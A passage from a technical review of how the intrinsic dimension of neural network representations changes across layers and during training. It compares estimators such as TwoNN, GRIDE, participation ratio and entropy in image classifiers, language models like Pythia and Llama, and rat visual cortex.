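Huang (2018), in *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks*, worked out how a linear measure of dimension changes through a random tanh network. The measure is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the variances along the $N$ principal axes of a layer's representations, then

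$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If all $N$ axes have equal variance, $D = N$. If one axis holds nearly all the variance, $D$ is close to 1.

Huang used layers of equal width and random inputs with weak correlations. The participation ratio fell from layer to layer at every width tested, and simulations agreed closely with the theory. The ratio falls because every unit in a layer mixes the same inputs. Even if the inputs are independent, any two mixtures are slightly correlated by chance. A layer of $N$ units has about $N^2/2$ pairs, so together these small correlations make the variance noticeably less even across directions.

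Let $\Sigma$ be the average squared covariance between two different units. When the inputs have unit variance, Huang's formula for how $\Sigma$ changes in the first layer is

$$N\Sigma^{1} \approx g^2\kappa^2\left(N\Sigma^{0} + 1\right)$$

The superscripts number the layers, with 0 for the input. The weights have variance $g/N$, and $\kappa$ is the average squared slope of tanh. The added 1 represents the correlations that random mixing creates even when $\Sigma^0 = 0$.

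Linear units with $g = 1$ are a simple example, because $\kappa = 1$ and the variance of each unit stays about the same. If the inputs are independent, $N\Sigma$ is 1 after one layer, 2 after two and 3 after three. The participation ratio is approximately $N/(1 + N\Sigma)$, so it falls to $N/2$, $N/3$ and $N/4$. But the true ID is still $N$, because a square random matrix is invertible with probability 1.

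A falling participation ratio is therefore compatible with Ansuini and colleagues' flat TwoNN curve. The random layers stretch the cloud of points in some directions and squeeze it in others, which lowers the participation ratio but doesn't necessarily remove any direction of variation. When the input has a low ID, this has little effect on the TwoNN estimate, because the points vary locally in only a few directions and a wide random layer changes distances along all of them by nearly the same factor.

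Huang's main simulations used $g = 0.8$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so each layer shrinks squared distances to at most 80% of their previous size on average, which makes these networks ordered. We can't infer from these results how nearest-neighbour estimates would behave in a chaotic network.

### Random labels

Ansuini and colleagues tested the effect of the task by training a small network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels. The network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, the last with 10 output units. It learned the shuffled label of every training image but could not do better than chance on new images, because the labels had no connection to the digits.

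With correct labels, the estimated ID fell toward the output. With random labels, it grew considerably in the second half of the network and nearly reached 10, the maximum for 10 output units.

A network that has to memorise arbitrary labels may need many directions of variation in its last layers instead of a few. If every picture of a 7 has the label "7", the network can discard differences in slant and thickness. But if one 7 has the label "2" and a nearly identical one has the label "9", the network has to preserve or even amplify the small differences between them.

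This result is good evidence that the fall toward the output depends on what the network learns. We can infer little from it about the early rise, because this network had none even with correct labels. Repeating the test on a VGG or ResNet with a clear hump would show whether the early rise also requires labels that match the images.

The two training runs also differed in length and in their use of momentum, which carries part of each weight update over to the next. Ansuini and colleagues trained with correct labels for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) without momentum, and with random labels for at least 500 epochs with momentum. Longer training could explain some of the difference, although it seems unlikely to turn a fall into a large rise.

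### Shuffled text

Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the words in each of their three text collections, then cut them into passages of 20 words as before. Shuffling kept the word frequencies but removed the grammar and coherent meaning. When the five trained language models processed the shuffled passages, the estimated ID stayed low at all layers.

Shuffling the words of a text lowers the ID. Yet shuffled text contains more combinations of words than ordinary text, because almost any word can follow any other. This suggests that the hump depends on what the models extract from a passage, such as its grammar or topic, and not simply on how many combinations of words occur in the input.

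Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbour ranks for GRIDE separately for ordinary and shuffled text. This could have biased the comparison, since estimates at larger distances are often lower. But they used farther neighbours for shuffled text in only six of the fifteen combinations of model and collection, nearer neighbours in six, and the same ones in three. A consistent difference in scale therefore can't explain why the curves for shuffled text are lower.

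It is less clear whether shuffling removes the peak completely. Cheng and colleagues write in one place that the peak is "significantly reduced" and in another that it is absent. A small peak could remain because the last token still collects some information about the other words, even when their order makes no sense.

Shuffled text is also unlike anything in the models' training data. A low ID could mean that the text lacks structure or that the models have not learned to process such text. Ordinary text in a language that a model has never seen would help distinguish these explanations, because it has grammar and meaning but is unfamiliar to the model.

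### Training an image classifier

Ansuini and colleagues tracked intrinsic dimension across the layers of VGG-16 as it trained on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images, 500 from each category. The curve started flat, but during training the intrinsic dimension rose substantially in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones.

In a second run, with a lower learning rate chosen to show the early stages in more detail, the ID of the last hidden layer dropped quickly and then slowly increased. Earlier work on noisy labels had linked such an increase to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images at the expense of new ones, but here the ID increased without substantial overfitting. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that how ID changes during training probably depends on the architecture and the data.

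Huang found the reverse order in a deep belief network (a stack of two-layer models that each learn to reproduce their input) trained on artificial data. In a typical run, the participation ratio first increased and then decreased to a stable value, whereas in VGG-16's last hidden layer the drop came first. However, the two experiments used different tasks and measures of dimension.

### Pythia near the start of training

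Each Pythia model has 154 published checkpoints, from the random initial weights at step 0 to the final model at step 143,000. Cheng and colleagues used some of these checkpoints to follow the ID profile of Pythia-6.9B during training, and they write that untrained models have no peak. But the earliest checkpoint for which they list a GRIDE setting is step 512.

By step 512, Pythia had trained on about a billion tokens, because each step uses 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. This is only 0.36% of its training, but several other measurements suggest that representations change drastically in this period.

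Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Pythia and OLMo models with another linear measure, the effective rank. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal axis, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

It collapsed at the beginning of training, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. For Pythia, this period covers about 3 billion tokens, or the first 1,430 steps, so step 512 falls within it. Early checkpoints produced repetitive text that ignored the context.

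Two other works describe the same early drop. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), the participation ratio of Pythia-1.4B drops sharply from its starting value and then recovers. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measures the entropy of representations, roughly how widely they spread out, in five Pythia models with 410 million parameters. The representations first contract and then expand over roughly the first thousand training steps.

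The low curve at step 512 could therefore result from early training rather than from random weights. VGG-16's flat curve is not a reliable guide to step 0 either, because its inputs are photographs, which already have a low ID, while an untrained language model starts from random token embeddings.

In a model with a width of 4,096, the distances between random embeddings typically differ by only about 1%. A nearest-neighbour estimator would give a very high dimension for distances this similar. But passages that end in the same token start at the same point, so the estimate at step 0 could be high or low, depending partly on how often the last tokens repeat. According to *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025), the low ID of Pythia's token embeddings emerges early in training, which fits with random embeddings having a higher ID.

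The claim that untrained language models have no peak in intrinsic dimension is based on a model that had already had some training. Measuring the publicly available step 0 weights would settle the question.

### Growth and decline later in training

The evidence that intrinsic dimension grows during training is stronger after step 512. Cheng and colleagues compared checkpoints at steps 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 with the final model. Intrinsic dimension increased at every layer, and its curve across the layers became more sharply peaked.

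For two of the three text collections, the estimates use the 4th and 8th neighbours at step 512 but the 32nd and 64th at most later checkpoints. Nearer neighbours usually give a higher estimate, so this difference probably makes the growth look smaller than it was. For BookCorpus, all the listed checkpoints use the same neighbours.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, found a different pattern over training. They used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of representations of Wikipedia text in Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama-1.1B and four BLOOM models, then averaged the estimates over all layers. The average rose sharply at first and declined later.

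The table compares the measurements on Pythia.

| Work | Pythia model | Measure | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | GRIDE at each layer, one point per passage | no peak at the first checkpoint | grows at every layer |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | 2.8 billion | TwoNN averaged over layers, one point per token | rises sharply | declines |
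| Li and colleagues | 1 to 12 billion | effective rank, mainly at the last layer, one point per text | collapses, then expands | contracts |
| *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* | 1.4 billion | participation ratio within documents | drops sharply, then recovers | falls back |
| *Information Structure in Mappings* | 410 million, five models | entropy of the representations | contracts, then expands | contracts |

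All of these works except Cheng and colleagues' describe a decline late in training. For the three linear or entropy-based measures, this decline doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance and 99 others share the rest equally. The effective rank is then 2.2 and the participation ratio 1.2, although the points still vary in 100 directions. If training stretches a few directions, both measures can fall while the ID stays the same or grows. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), TwoNN estimates are also far below the effective rank, so the two don't measure the same quantity.

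The disagreement with Razzhigaev and colleagues is harder to explain, because TwoNN and GRIDE belong to the same family of estimators. Their cloud consists of individual tokens, so its ID depends on differences between words within a text as well as differences between whole texts. TwoNN also uses the two nearest neighbours, where noise matters most. Either difference, or the smaller model, could be responsible.

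Averaging over layers can also hide the rise-then-fall profile. In VGG-16, training raises intrinsic dimension in the early layers and lowers it in the late ones, so the average could rise, fall or hardly change. Averaging cannot explain why the two results on Pythia disagree, though, because Cheng and colleagues found growth at every layer.

The learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to control the rise and decline in TwoNN estimates. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no correlation between these changes and the period when the learning rate increases. They also found that ID was higher in TinyLlama-1.1B than in BLOOM-1.1B, both at its peak and at the end of training. The two models are nearly the same size but differ in architecture and training settings, and TinyLlama was trained on about nine times as many tokens.

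Li and colleagues found that the effective rank expands by a factor of two to three after the initial collapse. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions match the frequencies of short phrases in its training data more closely. The same sequence appears at intermediate layers as well as the last. In OLMo-2-7B, which they followed through about 4 trillion tokens of training, the effective rank later seems to expand and contract again, so a decline at one checkpoint may not be permanent.

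### Synthetic text, sudden learning and fine-tuning

In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) trained transformers on artificial sentences with known grammatical and semantic roles, such as who performs an action. This let them compare ID with what a model had learned about each role. They expected ID to start low, rise while the model learned the roles, and then level off or fall.

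They found that the ID stabilised around when the curvature of the loss (how sharply the error changes with the weights) dropped. The models also became more accurate on grammar and meaning around then. Like Razzhigaev and colleagues, they averaged TwoNN over the layers, so their results show when the overall ID changes but not when a hump forms.

*Less is More* (2025) studies models that learn addition modulo 197, in which only the remainder after division by 197 counts. Such models often memorise their training examples long before they suddenly begin to solve new ones, an effect known as grokking. Their estimated local dimension also drops, but the drop and the start of grokking both come at very different times, even in repeated runs with different random seeds.

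Cheng and colleagues followed one training run of one Pythia model size, so the exact steps at which the ID peak grew may not apply to another run. The five models in *Information Structure in Mappings* provide better evidence that early contraction and later expansion are reproducible, but this evidence doesn't cover nearest-neighbour ID.

Dimension can keep changing after a language model has finished learning to predict text. Li and colleagues also studied 8-billion-parameter Llama-based models at several stages of further training. The effective rank increased when the models learned from example responses or from pairs of better and worse responses. It decreased when they learned by reinforcement, with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

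The increase is in the same direction as in the LoRA experiment on Llama-3-8B, where fine-tuning raised the ID peak. But the increase here is in a linear measure, mainly at the last layer, while the LoRA result is a nearest-neighbour estimate in the middle of the network. How reinforcement learning affects the height of the ID peak is still an open question.

### What a flat curve rules out

Untrained VGG-16 has the same layers as the trained network, but its curve is flat, while the trained network's curve has a hump. The changing number of units per layer therefore cannot produce the hump by itself.

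Training may also change the estimator's bias, so a difference between the trained and untrained curves doesn't necessarily mean that the true ID changed. For example, trained ResNet-152 has hubs at its ID peak. If random weights don't produce similar hubs, that could explain part of the difference.

Even if an untrained network's curve is flat, architecture may still matter, because training may produce a hump only in some architectures. The hump can also depend on the data, since a deep ResNet shows one on ImageNet but not on MNIST. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* describes expansion followed by compression in decoders, which read text from left to right, but strong compression at the middle layers of an encoder, which processes all the words at once. Both have been trained, so training alone doesn't determine the shape.

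The flat curves that Ansuini and colleagues found with random weights come from only two versions of VGG-16. Recanatesi and colleagues found a rise in other untrained classifiers, so the result doesn't hold for all convolutional networks. Training clearly creates the hump in VGG-16 and makes the peak in language models higher and sharper after step 512, but the shape of the language models' curve at step 0 is still uncertain.

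## Does the profile survive a change in what is measured?

Most of the curves so far come from representing each input as one point and applying a nearest-neighbour estimator such as TwoNN or GRIDE. Other measures of dimension, and other ways of turning a text into points, can change the curve. For language models, one alternative gives nearly the opposite profile, with the lowest values in the middle layers.

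### Linear dimension

PC-ID is the number of principal components needed to hold 90% of the variance. It counts straight directions, so it can be far larger than the ID when the cloud bends. For example, pictures of a small bright spot at different positions along a row of 100 pixels have an ID of 1, because one number, the spot's position, describes each picture. But pictures whose spots don't overlap have no bright pixels in common, so they are perpendicular as vectors, and it takes dozens of principal components to hold 90% of the variance.

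In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues found a PC-ID of about 200, while TwoNN gave about 18. Across the layers and networks they tested, PC-ID was roughly ten to a hundred times larger than the TwoNN estimate. The 90% variance threshold used for PC-ID is arbitrary, because the variances along the principal axes declined smoothly, with no sudden drop that would suggest a natural number of components.

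Ansuini and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions. They generated a Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and the same covariance as the real data. The TwoNN estimate for the Gaussian cloud was two orders of magnitude higher and grew with the number of points, while the estimate for the real data stayed stable. A small sample alone therefore can't explain the low estimate for VGG-16.

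The growth makes sense because a Gaussian cloud also varies slightly in many minor directions, which matter more as added points bring neighbours closer together.

Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the representations lie on a curved surface. The Gaussian control doesn't establish this by itself, because it lacks the clusters of the real data as well as the curvature. A hundred flat sheets, each extending in its own two directions, have an ID of 2 but span 200 straight directions. The last hidden layer of a classifier groups images by category, so clusters could account for part of the gap between the ID and the number of straight directions.

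The shape of the PC-ID curve also tells us little about what VGG-16 learned, since it was similar before and after training.

### Entropy across inputs

Another linear measure, von Neumann entropy, gives a different result. Put the representations of $n$ inputs into the rows of a matrix $Z$, after subtracting their mean. The Gram matrix $ZZ^\top$ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs. Divide each of its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to 1. The entropy is

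$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If the only nonzero eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Three equal eigenvalues would give the maximum for three directions, $\ln 3 = 1.10$. Eigenvalues of 9.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give only 0.11, although the points still vary in three directions.

The shares equal the shares of variance along the principal axes, so the entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank that Li and colleagues used to track language models through training.

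Schulte and Rügamer found that this entropy and the estimated ID both rose strongly in the early layers of their three language models and fell again later. They saw a similar match in their three vision transformers and in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The rise and fall thus doesn't depend on nearest-neighbour estimators. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that estimated ID may really reflect how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions.

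The evidence for this is that curves plotted on separate axes look alike, but their scales are quite different. Doubling the effective rank adds only 0.69 to the entropy. The sample size also limits the entropy. Schulte and Rügamer used 500 images per category for the convolutional networks. After centring, these can vary in at most 499 directions, so the entropy can't exceed about 6.2.

Their result seems to conflict with the claim of Ansuini and colleagues that linear measures don't reveal the hump. The measures differ, since PC-ID counts each component equally until together they explain 90% of the variance, while entropy gives large components more influence. The comparisons differ too. Ansuini and colleagues relied partly on an untrained network, whereas Schulte and Rügamer measured only trained ones. Entropy could follow the ID in trained networks and still behave like PC-ID when the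 weights are random. Measuring entropy in the untrained VGG-16, where the TwoNN curve is flat, would test how closely entropy tracks the ID.

### Compression valleys

Other researchers have applied nearly the same formula to language models and found the lowest entropy in the middle layers, a pattern they call a compression valley.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured prompt entropy. They computed it from a matrix whose rows represent the tokens of a single prompt, without subtracting the mean. On text from WikiText-103, prompt entropy dipped strongly in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, which reads all the words of a text at once, and the state-space model Mamba had a flatter curve than Pythia.

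Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the earlier ones. Among the five vision transformers they compared, AIM, which predicts image patches in order, also had an entropy valley. The valley in iGPT is instead a dip in the ID of a cloud of whole images.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the entropy valley to a single token. In many language models, the first token's vector becomes far longer after a few layers, often by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. This is called a massive activation. In six models reading mathematics problems, prompt entropy fell at the same layers where the first token's vector grew.

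A short calculation shows why the entropy has to fall. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the others, and write $M = |x_0|^2$ and $R = \sum_{i \ge 1} |x_i|^2$. The largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is the greatest total squared length that the tokens have along any one direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, this total is $M + \alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of $R$ that lies in that direction. The eigenvalues add up to $M + R$, so the largest share satisfies

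$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

Suppose the first token in a prompt has a vector of length 1,000, and the other 100 tokens have vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 100, so the first direction holds at least 99.99% of the total, and the entropy is at most 0.0015. Without the first token, the entropy would be $\ln 100 = 4.6$, the maximum for 100 tokens. With it, the entropy would be this low however the other 100 tokens were arranged.

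The first token would barely change the TwoNN estimate. Its nearest and second-nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of those distances is close to zero. Adding one such point to 100 others raises the estimate by about 1%. Prompt entropy can therefore collapse while the estimated ID of the same tokens hardly changes.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the output of the first block's MLP for the first token in Llama-3-8B. The token's vector then stayed within a factor of two of the others. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, which is good evidence that the massive activation causes the valley in this model. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations form in more than one stage, and the compression disappears only when all the stages are removed.

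The valley ends because the vectors of the other tokens start to grow at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.6. By the last layers, the ratio of the length of the first token's vector to theirs has fallen from more than 1,000 to less than 10.

Skean and colleagues' measurements of entropy at several points within each block fit this account. The strong drop appeared only after the block had added its output to the residual stream. The outputs of self-attention and the MLP showed only mild compression, as did the normalised vectors that enter self-attention. Normalisation gives the first token's vector about the same length as the others, so it can no longer dominate the total.

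*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) describes similar curves in two newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, matrix entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply and then climbs to a peak around layer 27. Entropy in Qwen3-4B-Instruct follows the same pattern and peaks at layer 28. Schulte and Rügamer found the opposite pattern in the base version of the same Llama model. Instruction tuning could contribute to this difference, but a simpler explanation is that the two studies calculated entropy differently.

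### How the two entropy curves can differ

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the entropy valley at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.85, which includes most of the range where Cheng and colleagues found high estimated ID. Both studies measured Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. The curves also change in opposite directions during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the entropy valley appears around step 1,000 and persists, while the estimated ID keeps growing after step 512.

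One difference is centring, since a large component shared by the vectors dominates the entropy unless one subtracts the mean. This effect could be large. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average cosine similarity between the last-token vectors of different prompts was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. For vectors of equal length, this average equals the shared component's fraction of the squared length.

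Suppose the prompts vary equally in 100 directions around their mean, and the mean is perpendicular to all of them. The centred entropy is 4.6. Without centring, the entropy is 4.2 at an average cosine similarity of 0.2, but only 1.4 at 0.8.

Centring alone probably doesn't explain the opposite shapes. The average similarity between prompts hardly changed from layer to layer, except at the last layer, so leaving out the centring would lower the whole entropy curve without creating a valley in the middle. Centring wouldn't remove the valley within a prompt either, because subtracting the mean would still leave the first token extremely far from the others.

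The more important difference is which points are included in the cloud. Cheng and colleagues, like Schulte and Rügamer, used only the last token of each text, so their calculations excluded the huge vector of the first token. But massive activations can also occur on delimiters, and a few passages ending in such a token could lower the entropy of the last-token cloud with little effect on its estimated ID.

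Even without massive activations, dimension within a prompt can fall while dimension across prompts rises. This would happen if the tokens of each prompt moved toward a shared vector representing its topic, while the topic vectors moved apart in many directions. Skean and colleagues derive a result in which low prompt entropy limits the variety across prompts, but it holds only under certain conditions on the data and the model.

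Prompt entropy and ID respond differently to random text. Skean and colleagues found that replacing tokens with random ones raised prompt entropy in Pythia-410M, especially in the first few layers. The words in a random prompt are mostly unrelated, so its tokens differ more from one another. But when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their texts, the estimated ID across passages stayed low at every layer. A model's representations may vary widely within a random text even if they differ little from one random text to another.

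### Last token, average or every token

One can also represent a text by the average of its token vectors, as Valeriani and colleagues did for proteins and images. With this choice, intrinsic dimension still rose early and then fell in ESM-2 and iGPT. Cheng and colleagues report that the same study included a preliminary analysis of one language model on one dataset, which also showed an early peak, then a valley, and less consistent signs of a second peak.

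Averages are a useful check on the rise because, unlike last-token vectors, they don't start out identical for every text that ends in the same word. Comparing the two methods on the same passages and model would show how much of the rise depends on that shared starting point.

The choice may also affect which layers seem to carry meaning. Valeriani and colleagues found that neighbours most often share a label in the valley after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that information about grammar and meaning becomes accessible at the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this disagreement may come partly from averaging over tokens and partly from using a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a trained one.

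Massive activations complicate averaging token vectors in language models. If every prompt begins with the same special token, that token has the same vector in every prompt, because it can't receive information from later tokens. In the earlier example with 100 ordinary tokens, the first token adds a vector of length 9.9 to the average, while the ordinary tokens together add one of length 0.1.

If all prompts have the same length, this addition shifts every point equally, which does not affect TwoNN or centred entropy but dominates uncentred entropy. If the lengths vary, the shift varies too. It would be 9.9 with 100 ordinary tokens and 9.0 with 110, a difference much larger than anything the ordinary tokens contribute. The cloud would then stretch along one direction that mainly reflects prompt length. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

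A third option is to treat every token as a point. Schulte and Rügamer discuss a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues, *The geometry of tokens in internal representations of large language models*, which found that tokens within the same prompt point in increasingly similar directions across the layers of Llama. Schulte and Rügamer saw no such trend between the last tokens of different prompts. They consider the increase in similarity within a prompt unsurprising, since its tokens exchange information in every block.

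A growing component common to all tokens lowers uncentred entropy, so it could deepen a compression valley. It doesn't by itself lower the estimated ID, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the distances between tokens unchanged.

Nearest-neighbour estimates for a single prompt are also noisy. Even if the tokens were independent, the standard deviation of the TwoNN estimate would be about 24% of the true value for 20 tokens and 3% for 1,000. Pooling tokens from many prompts gives more points, but those points then vary between texts as well as within them.

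The rise doesn't always appear when each point is a token instead of a whole text. Mussabayev and Mussabayev found that the TwoNN estimate for text tokens fell in the first few layers of the two multimodal models they studied. The tokens came from only 16 examples, but we still shouldn't assume that a profile measured with one point per text describes the tokens inside a text.

### Near and far neighbours

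In ResNet-152, using farther neighbours flattened the hump, because Doimo's estimates fell most in the layers where they were highest.

For language models, the shape seems less sensitive. When Cheng and colleagues halved or doubled the neighbour ranks, their curves barely changed. But this check is weakest at the peak, because the higher the ID, the less the distance to a neighbour changes with the neighbour's rank.

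Cheng and colleagues used the same neighbour ranks for every layer of a model on a given text collection, so changes in rank can't have produced the hump. The ranks differed between models, which makes their peak heights harder to compare. On WikiText, they used the 16th and 32nd neighbours for OPT, the 32nd and 64th for Pythia and OLMo, and the 64th and 128th for Llama and Mistral. Nearer neighbours often give higher estimates, so part of OPT's high ID could come from the smaller scale.

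The same problem affects the comparison between Pythia models of different sizes. Cheng and colleagues used the 16th and 32nd neighbours for the 12-billion-parameter model, but the 32nd and 64th for the two smaller ones. Some of the growth in peak height between 6.9 and 12 billion parameters might therefore come from the change in neighbour ranks rather than from model size. That part is probably small, since halving the ranks changed the other estimates little. The larger increase between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters isn't affected.

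### The closing normalisation

The extra normalisation after a language model's final block can distort the last point of its curve. This step divides each vector by a measure of its size, then multiplies each unit by a learned weight.

Normalisation can change the TwoNN estimate because it doesn't change every distance by the same factor. The vectors differ in length, and two passages whose vectors point in the same direction but have very different lengths are far apart before normalisation and coincide after it. The learned weights can also stretch some axes more than others, which changes the nearest neighbours again. If all the vectors had the same length and all the weights were equal, every distance would change by the same factor and the estimate would stay the same.

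Schulte and Rügamer found that the average cosine similarity between prompts drops at the last layer, most visibly in Pythia, and they attribute this to the normalisation. They leave the last layer out of most of their main plots. But the normalisation can't explain a second peak that spans several layers, because the earlier layers in the curve have not gone through this step.

Normalising every layer treats them all alike. Doimo and colleagues used normalised vectors from every block in their study of few-shot prompting, and the estimated ID of Llama-3-8B still rose and then fell. The hump in this model therefore does not require variation in vector length.

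The table lists the effect of each choice on the two parts of the profile.

| Choice | Effect on the rise | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|---|
| PC-ID instead of TwoNN | similar PC-ID curve in trained and untrained VGG-16, so no sign of learning | much higher values, about 200 instead of 18 in the last hidden layer |
| Centred entropy across inputs | remains | remains |
| Uncentred entropy of the tokens in one prompt | often replaced by an early drop | replaced by low middle layers and a late recovery |
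| Average over tokens instead of the last token | remains in ESM-2 and iGPT | remains, often with a second rise |
| Each token as a point, with TwoNN | absent for text in two multimodal models | early drop, then nearly level |
| Farther neighbours | smaller in ResNet-152, little change in language models | smaller in ResNet-152, little change in language models |
| Normalisation at the last layer only | no effect | can add a jump at the last layer |

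## Why does the estimate rise and then fall?

Researchers have proposed different causes for the rise and the fall. The best-tested explanation of the rise is that raw images vary far more in a few directions than in the others, and the early layers make this variation more even.

### Stretched data

If 1,000 points are scattered at random over a rectangle 100,000 units long and 1 unit wide, their true ID is 2, because the rectangle is a flat surface. A point's nearest neighbour is about 50 units away on average, almost entirely along the length. A sideways difference of 1 unit increases a distance of 50 to only 50.01, so the width barely affects the distances to the two nearest neighbours. TwoNN therefore returns about 1, as it would for points on a line.

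Now suppose a layer divides the length by 100,000 and leaves the width unchanged. The points now fill a square, so neighbours differ in both directions and TwoNN returns about 2. The estimate has doubled, although the layer has only shrunk one direction. A large enough sample from the original rectangle would also have given 2, but bringing the typical nearest neighbour within 0.1 units there takes about 2.5 million points.

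*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in general terms, for a manifold with one coordinate multiplied by a large factor. Ansuini and colleagues had earlier proposed this mechanism for image classifiers. Photographs differ greatly in brightness and contrast. A change in brightness shifts all the pixels together, so it puts two images far apart, but it is little help in telling whether they show a koala. If the early layers remove such differences, many smaller ones start to determine which images are neighbours, and the estimated ID rises. Ansuini and colleagues compare this to whitening, which rescales data so that every direction has the same variance.

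A convolutional filter can easily remove brightness. If every pixel in a patch gets brighter by $c$, the filter's output changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights. The output doesn't change when the weights add up to zero, as they do in a filter that detects an edge by subtracting one side of the patch from the other.

### Random brightness on MNIST

Ansuini and colleagues tested this explanation on their small MNIST network, which had shown no rise. For each image, they drew a random number between 0 and 100 and added it to every pixel. This stretched the cloud of images along one direction, and the TwoNN estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3.

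A rough calculation suggests why the estimate didn't fall to 1. If the original pixel values run from 0 to 1, the new brightness axis is 2,800 units long, because shifting each of 784 pixels by 100 moves an image a distance of $100 \times \sqrt{784}$. Ansuini and colleagues ran TwoNN on 1,800 test images at a time, so adjacent images on this axis are about 1.6 units apart on average. Two random digits were typically about 10 units apart before the change. An image therefore has about a dozen others within 10 units of it in brightness, and which of these is nearest still depends partly on the shapes of the digits.

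The network trained on the altered images reached about 98% accuracy, and its estimated ID now rose and then fell. The architecture and the digits were unchanged, so the added brightness is the most likely cause of the rise. Training also ran longer and used momentum, but these changes can't explain the lower estimate at the input, which is measured before any layer. Much of the hump probably comes from that lower starting point. Once the network has removed the brightness, the estimate can return to values that the original digits would have given.

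The experiment shows that a strong irrelevant feature is enough to produce a rise, but not that such features cause the rise in a VGG or a ResNet trained on photographs. In ResNet-152, the input images form a light cluster and a dark one, and this division has disappeared by the ID peak, which is consistent with that explanation. A more direct test would be to equalise the brightness and contrast of the ImageNet photographs before training and check whether the rise shrinks.

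### Rat visual cortex

In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) looked for the same profile in the rat visual cortex. They used existing recordings from anaesthetised rats shown 10 objects, each in 38 versions varying in position, size, rotation and other properties. The recordings cover four areas that process images roughly in sequence: 228 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), 131 in area LM, 260 in LI and 152 in LL.

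Each of the 380 pictures gives one point in each area, with each neuron's average spike count as a coordinate. The TwoNN estimate rose from V1 through LM to a peak in LI, then fell in LL to a value still above V1's.

More neurons were available from some areas than from others, which could distort the comparison. Muratore and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate with random subsets of neurons and extrapolated to very large populations. The order of the areas was the same at every population size.

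An earlier analysis of the same recordings found that single neurons carry progressively less information about brightness and contrast from V1 to LL. Muratore and colleagues consider the matching rise in ID strong support for the idea that removing such information raises the estimate. But the recordings show only that the two changes occur along the same pathway. Other properties also change from V1 to LI, including how well neurons distinguish objects seen from different angles, and nobody tested whether changing the brightness information would change the ID.

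The fall is even weaker evidence, because it is small and comes from only one area. Muratore and colleagues point out that LL is not the last stage of the pathway, and that the final layers of a classifier may be more like brain regions for memory and decisions than like visual areas.

Their measurements on VGG-16 complicate the explanation. They passed 1,500 ImageNet photographs through the network and calculated how much information single units carry about properties of the image patch they respond to. Information about brightness fell throughout the network, and training caused a very large loss in the first layers. A random filter often has weights of the same sign, so it responds to brightness, while the weights of a trained filter nearly cancel out.

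In the trained network, information about contrast grew until the third convolutional layer and then fell sharply. Information about edge orientation and corners peaked at the fifth. The ID of VGG networks on ImageNet peaks at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, which is roughly layers 3 to 6 of VGG-16. So only brightness information declines while the ID is rising. Information about contrast, which Ansuini and colleagues also counted as irrelevant, builds up over much of the rise and disappears mainly afterwards.

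The later loss of contrast information depends on training. When Muratore and colleagues kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and used random weights after it, contrast information kept growing through the random convolutional layers. But they measured single units, and the ID depends on all the units together. Many units together could still carry information about contrast or brightness after each one has lost it.

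### Generating features

Recanatesi and colleagues propose that the estimate rises because the early layers generate many features of the image, such as edges and textures, and falls because later layers select the few that help with the task.

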